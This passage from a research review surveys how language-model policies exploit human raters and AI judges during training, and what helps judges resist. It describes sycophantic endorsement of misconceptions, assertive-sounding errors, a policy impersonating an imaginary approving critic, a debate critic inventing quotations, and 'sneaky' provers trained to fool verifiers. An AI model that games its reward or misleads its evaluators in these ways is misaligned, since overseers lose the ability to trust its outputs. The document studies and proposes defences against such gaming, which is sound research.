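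The programming result is the most convincing. The policy received most problem descriptions in full, and its reward gave some information about correctness, because a program that fails an easy test is wrong. The policy trained on true correctness presumably had the same length limits, and its false-positive rate rose much less, so the limits alone probably don't explain the effect, though they may have made the programs harder to read. However, the reward came from two simple tests instead of a model of human preferences, so this setting is closer to training with a superficial checker than to standard RLHF.

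### Confident wording and mistaken beliefs

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how people judge answers, without training a new policy. They instructed several language models to answer in an assertive or a cautious tone and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who checked the answers for errors. To estimate the true error rates, they annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

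The workers missed some factual errors in general, and more when the answer sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers, who had designed the tones themselves, admit that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

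A separate group of workers rated the overall quality of the answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. In another part of the study, factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did. Training a policy on such ratings would therefore reward assertive answers even when they might be wrong, much like training it with an AI judge that penalizes hedging.

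The evidence that human feedback has actually made models more assertive is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

People may also reward an answer for agreeing with a mistaken belief. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval this way. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and obtained two replies to each. One convincingly endorsed the misconception, while the other corrected it and explained why it was wrong. For each endorsement, the researchers used the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers without internet access then chose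 between the replies.

The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 also usually rated the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the endorsement higher 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the reward model rated the endorsement higher 95% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues ranked misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 gave each of being true. Some of the reward model's failures on the hardest ones may therefore come from errors it shared with Claude 2. The workers did not take part in the ranking, so their own decline is better evidence that some of the same falsehoods mislead both people and models. The test was also unusually hard, because the researchers had asked a model to write sycophantic replies and kept only the most polished.

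Evidence from ordinary training data is more mixed. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from one of Anthropic's preference datasets and measured which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but people also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

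*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined that dataset and two others, considering whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. These datasets therefore don't uniformly reward flattery. In studies with human participants, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with others. People may be poor judges of such advice when it flatters them. The crowdworkers in the misconceptions study were not the ones being flattered.

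### Errors that people can't easily check

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and examined how well people catch errors on tasks of varying difficulty. They classed each model answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, a category that included refusals, evasions and unusable text. Models tuned to follow instructions were correct more often than untuned ones, but they also gave more incorrect answers because they avoided far fewer questions.

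The researchers then asked participants, most of them non-experts, to classify models' answers. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks on which participants rarely mistook wrong answers for correct ones. Both are simple to check. Anyone can compare the letters of a proposed word with those of the anagram, but checking whether a model has named the largest city within 98 km of Altea takes a map and population figures.

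Participants also did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, although people can often recognise a difficult question and the models made more errors on those. *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* similarly warns mathematicians that compelling prose can keep a reader from recognising errors.

The *Nature* study doesn't show that human approval caused the models' errors. Its tuned models were trained in various ways, and the tuned BLOOM models had no RLHF. Some of the apparent loss of caution also came from untuned models producing text that didn't answer the question, which isn't evidence of good judgement. Zhou and colleagues tested only models from 2023 or earlier, and none that used tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. The study is better evidence that people overlook errors they can't easily check than that a particular training method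 produces more of them.

### Human and AI judges compared

Time limits affect both kinds of judge. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,800 words and takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had three minutes for the whole task. The people who set the gold labels for the same questions had no time limit, so the evaluators' errors probably reflect the limit more than human ability. An AI judge's limit is usually the number of tokens it can write, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee more checking. The judge's evaluations in the Google DeepMind experiment became shorter as the policy learned to exploit it, while the human evaluators kept up their effort after the policy's training.

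People and AI judges also have different knowledge, but both can fail to use it. An AI judge may have more factual knowledge than a crowdworker and solve a problem faster, but the judge in Zhou's main experiment accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. A person can often look things up or run a program, but Sharma and colleagues blocked internet access, and Wen and colleagues did not let programming evaluators copy code into a chatbot. People with their usual tools might catch more errors than these studies suggest. But Wen and colleagues note that much real feedback comes from anonymous, untrained users who may spend only a minute on an answer.

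Human verdicts are less consistent than those of a frozen AI judge. Hosking and colleagues had several crowdworkers check the same answers for factual errors and measured their agreement at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 for spotting refusals. Combining several people's verdicts can reduce the random part of their mistakes, but not a bias that most of them share, such as trust in an assertive tone. A frozen AI judge's mistakes are more regular, so a policy can learn them more easily.

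Training requires many verdicts, which favours AI judges. The corrected run by Chandna and colleagues graded 30,000 answers. At three minutes each, people would need 1,500 hours, ten times as long as the entire human study by Wen and colleagues. An AI judge can grade every answer, but this also gives the policy thousands of chances to produce errors that the judge accepts.

People can't grade every answer, so a policy trained on human feedback is usually scored by a reward model trained on people's grades. The policy can exploit the errors the reward model learned from people as well as the reward model's own errors. A developer with an AI judge can avoid these extra errors by using the judge's verdicts directly.

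Some errors fool both people and automatic graders. Wen and colleagues trained policies only on automatic rewards, but people accepted more of the policies' wrong answers after training. In the misconceptions study, both the crowdworkers and the reward model did worse on the harder items. Neither result shows that people and automatic graders miss all the same errors.

There is less evidence about whether policies trained against AI judges also fool people. Zhou, Wang, and Kenton and colleagues tested their policies' errors on AI judges and against gold labels, but not on independent human evaluators. A hurried reader would probably miss one wrong sum in a neat solution. Most people would be more suspicious of a solution that included praise from an imaginary critic called Bob. If developers had people read a sample of the accepted answers, they would probably discover the imaginary critic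 sooner than the wrong sum.

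## Giving the judge a way to check

Researchers have tried to help judges in four main ways. They have had the judge solve the problem before it compares answers, had a second model criticize the answer, given the judge documents to check claims against, and trained the policy to write solutions that a weaker model can follow. Some of these methods work only if the judge can already do much of the task itself.

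### Answering before comparing

Zhou's remedy mainly changes the order of the judge's work. The judge still sees the policy's answer, but it has to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing the two, and it accepts only if they match. In the picture-counting problem, a judge that had written 41 would have had to reject 31, however tidy the policy's steps were.

When the Qwen3-4B judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2% of the trained policy's wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only instructed to recompute the solution. Its own answers were right 97% of the time. The same rule lowered the Llama-3.1-8B judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers to 3.5%.

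The false-positive rate drops because the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's. The judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate of 7%. The measured rate is well below 7% because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem usually differ. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the false-positive rate would equal the judge's error rate.

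A judge that can see the policy's answer may still copy it, so Zhou also tested a blind judge, which solves the problem without seeing that answer. The software then compares the two results. On the full test set, the blind judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before the policy's training and 1.0% afterwards. It accepted 97% of correct answers.

Zhou then used the blind verdict as the training reward. Over three seeds, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary judge's false-positive rate had risen from 65% to 89%. The new reward removed the incentive to write convincing errors, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same, which is unsurprising given how little the policy had learned from gold labels.

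The result held when Zhou trained the Gemma policy with a blind Qwen3-4B judge. In all three seeds, approval stayed almost equal to accuracy, and the judge accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers. However, this judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge in the Gemma runs, so some of the improvement may come from the higher limit.

A blind judge in effect writes its own answer key. It ignores the policy's reasoning, so a bad argument that ends in the right number passes. On a problem the judge gets wrong, it rejects every correct answer and accepts only answers that repeat its mistake. If a judge could solve 40% of a set of hard problems, a policy that solved all of them would get no reward on the other 60%. This hardly mattered in Zhou's main experiment, because the judge could solve nearly all the problems. The judge and the policy were the same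 network, but the policy had to answer with its reasoning switched off, so the judge was much better at the task.

The programming problems are a harder test. The table shows how many percentage points each judge's approval rate was above the true pass rate when the judge chose among 16 programs written by Qwen3-1.7B.

| Judge | Reads the program directly | Sketches its own solution first | Writes its own full program first |
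|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.8 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 | 19.7 |

Solving the problem first helped the 8B judge but hurt the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong and so gave it a poor standard for checking the policy's. Even the 8B judge's approval rate remained well above the pass rate. Two correct programs can look very different, so the judge can't check the policy's program just by comparing it with its own, as it could with two numbers. It still has to decide whether the policy's program works, and the ceiling from the arithmetic problems no longer applies.

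The method therefore helps a judge that can do the task but defers to the answer it is shown, and offers little to one that can't. It also needs answers that software can compare, although Zhou suggests that a judge of open-ended work could commit to a rubric or tests instead.

### A critic that attacks the answer

In a debate, a stronger model acts as a critic, looking for faults in the answer and explaining them. The judge only has to decide whether the objection holds. A judge that could never have solved the problem may still be able to check one suspicious step.

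*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) showed that training models to debate could make a judge more accurate. The debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about a text. Kenton and colleagues instead let the policy choose its own answer and asked whether a critic would stop it from learning to exploit its judge.

They reused the competition problems, the frozen Gemini judge and the baseline from their earlier comparison, but added Bob, the critic whom the baseline policy had only impersonated. The same model, under different prompts, wrote a solution and then criticised it as Bob in at most 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge read both. The solver's reward was again the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

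Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with gold labels as the reward. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. That is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Accuracy levelled off instead of falling, and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. That is worth more than the two points suggest, because a developer without gold labels wouldn't know when to stop. The policy also stopped short of the baseline's impersonations, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

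The difference in peaks is less certain than it looks. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but acknowledged that this is too high because several answers to the same question are not independent evidence. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits and prompts, and the baseline figure pools three. Debate also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. A policy that learns more slowly takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses, which may explain part of the delay.

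### The critic's own exploitation of the judge

The critic's reward rises whenever the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is wrong. In most runs, the prompt told the critic, Bob, to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved the same way as in a run whose prompt asked him for the strongest evidence against the solution. Some of his objections correctly identified skipped steps, while others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

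Without a word limit, Bob's replies grew long and he won on almost every problem. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues add that the policy's accuracy then collapsed. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restricts it. Limits of up to 150 words were enough here, but a short reply may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

The team defends Bob's aggression by arguing that developers would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. His false claims would then matter only if they distorted the solver's reward. This defence is reasonable, but a distorted reward could still steer the solver away from correct solutions that are easy to attack.

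Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training. A solver can improve even while the critic misleads the judge. Suppose the critic's objections leave the judge accepting only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge then rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still three times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward. An algorithm that compares several answers to the same question can learn from that difference.

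Kenton and colleagues found similar evidence when they prompted both the solver and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The judge performed worse than with the usual prompts, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same. A critic's dishonesty seems to do less harm than a solver's, at least while correct answers keep some advantage.

The two experiments differ in ways that make their conflicting results on exploitation hard to interpret. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as the policy, and it could already solve most of their easier problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens.

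### Debate with a judge that cannot solve the problem

To see whether debate helps a judge that can't rely on its own solution, Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with their weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and could write only a short answer. Adding a critic improved both the verdicts and the solver's accuracy. Letting the solver reply to the critic, which had made no difference with the ordinary judge, improved both further. The solver's accuracy then nearly matched what it had reached with the ordinary judge and a critic but no reply.

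The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. When the solver couldn't reply, Bob invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge easily accepted this. When the solver could reply, it wrote in capitals and made accusations too. But the judge focused more on the mathematics, perhaps because it had two conflicting accounts to compare. These results are some of the best evidence that outside help can make up for a judge's lack of ability even when there are no gold labels, although they cover only one judge model and one kind of problem.

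Even a well-informed critic may fail to persuade the judge. In another experiment, the team froze the solver and used gold labels to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

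Elasky and colleagues studied the same problem without training a policy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* names two conditions for debate to help. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when it hears only from the answer's author. The judge must also treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify, instead of summarising it as testimony. The judge's raw ability didn't predict where debate helped.

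Yet *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same research, says that the judge has to be above a capability threshold. The pairings that met this condition included Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. The two accounts are compatible if verifying an objection takes some skill, but a different one from solving the problem. A judge without enough of that skill could not tell a real fault from an invented one.

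It is also unclear how much training the critic needs. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, frozen critics were no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver. Gould and colleagues, who selected answers instead of training a policy, found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little. The two studies' tasks and methods differ too much to say which result is more general.

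### Claims checked against documents

Debate can expose a bad argument, but it may miss a factual error that both models make, such as giving the same wrong birthplace for a cellist. For factual questions, the judge can search for documents and check the answer against them.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* compares rewards unusually directly because it trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, under several of them. One was an AI judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. Another was the share of an answer's claims that web pages supported, as measured by the tool VeriScore. The paper's own reward was 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved pages, and 0 if it found any. The table gives the share of incorrect claims in long answers and the AlpacaEval score, which reflects an AI judge's preferences.

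| Reward | Incorrect claims | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| AI judge's quality rating | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction with documents | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Training on the quality rating made answers slightly less accurate. The same happened with the smaller Qwen3-4B, where incorrect claims rose from 66.2% to 68.1%. These increases in error are small, but they show how a general judge's reward affects factual claims when the starting model stays the same. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's rating by only 0.1 points.

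The all-or-nothing reward cut errors without making answers much less helpful. In biographies, the policy dropped mostly false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy also kept its knowledge. When the researchers made it answer every PopQA question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training.

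This reward also has loopholes. The checker looks only for contradictions, so a false claim passes if the retrieved pages don't cover the subject. A very short answer also makes few claims that the pages could contradict. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and preventing this required a stronger penalty.

Rewarding the share of supported claims creates a different problem, because a policy can raise it with true statements that nobody asked for. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes an early model that was asked who Leon Wildes is. It said that he is an immigration attorney and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage this, the researchers gave each answer up to three kinds of reward:

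F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR.

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that search results support. R is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. (The added 1 in the first term already favours detail a little. One true claim on its own earns 0.5, while nine earn 0.9.)

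The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of these terms and averaged the results over six sets of factual requests. GPT-4o chose between the trained and original models' answers.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
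| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GPT-4o least preferred the version with the most accurate and most detailed answers. Documents can show that a claim is true, but not whether it answers the question. Adding the relevance judge fixed most of this problem and lowered precision by less than two points. An AI judge's preference can evidently be useful when another part of the reward checks the facts.

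No one checked these results by hand, which the researchers estimated would cost about $4 per answer. The researchers used different models to check answers in training and in the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to satisfy one checker. But both checkers split answers into claims and searched the web, so they could share that method's weaknesses.

The checkers in these experiments were also fairly strong. Llama-3.3-70B checked the claims of an 8B policy in one study, and Qwen3-32B checked those of 4B and 8B policies in the other. Finding a contradiction in a passage is easier than knowing the fact beforehand, so a smaller checker might do well too. But documents can't help when nobody has written down the answer, as with a new research question.

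Searching during training is slow. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* brought that below five seconds with a faster version. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by preparing a checklist of facts in advance and using a reward model to estimate whether claims are true. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) extends document checks to the policy's reasoning. A language model compares each sentence with the evidence, and the policy earns a further reward for a correct final answer, which has to be checked against an answer key.

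### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A developer can also train the policy to make the judge's work easier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family. They call the policy a prover and the judge a verifier. The verifier is also trained, unlike the frozen judges in most of the other experiments.

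Each round of the game has two stages. First, the verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions until it scores the correct ones higher. Then the prover trains in two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. It earns a high reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, or with an incorrect one in the "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier trains on solutions from both roles, including the most convincing errors the prover has produced so far.

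Over several rounds, the prover took longer to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound, with a single flaw such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation.

The researchers also attacked the verifiers with separately trained provers. One of these earned its reward only from the verifier's score, much as a policy does when it trains on a judge's verdicts. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier pretrained with about a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers pretrained with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable until round 4.

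A judge much weaker than the policy can therefore become hard to fool, but it can't be too weak. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's budget, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover also did badly because it didn't become more robust from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because a prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings.

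The method needs gold labels to teach the verifier which solutions are correct and to distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones when rewarding the prover. A developer who has such labels could train the policy on them directly to give correct answers, without a judge's approval. The game's purpose is to keep solutions easy to check. It might also help on unlabelled questions if the verifier's skill and the prover's habits carried over, but Kirchner and colleagues leave training without full labels to future work.

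Training on correctness alone made solutions harder to check. The prover began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged them less accurately and more slowly than the original model's solutions. After the prover-verifier game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and more of its solutions were correct. But this prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only on correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

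Solutions that were easier for a small verifier to check were also easier for hurried people. In a pilot study, the contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on, so people and small models may share some weaknesses. The pilot had design flaws, so this second result deserves less weight.

A tidy layout alone doesn't have the same benefit. Kenton and colleagues asked their policy to write its solutions in short numbered steps, hoping this would make them easier for the judge to follow. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The judge was frozen, so it never learned from the errors the new format didn't expose.

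*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the prover's work between two models. A solver trains only for correctness, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check. The paper proves that, at equilibrium, the translator's version is checkable and faithful to the solver's solution. It also reports stable training without a legibility tax. The solver still needs a reliable source of correct answers to learn from, because a faithful translation of a wrong solution is also wrong.
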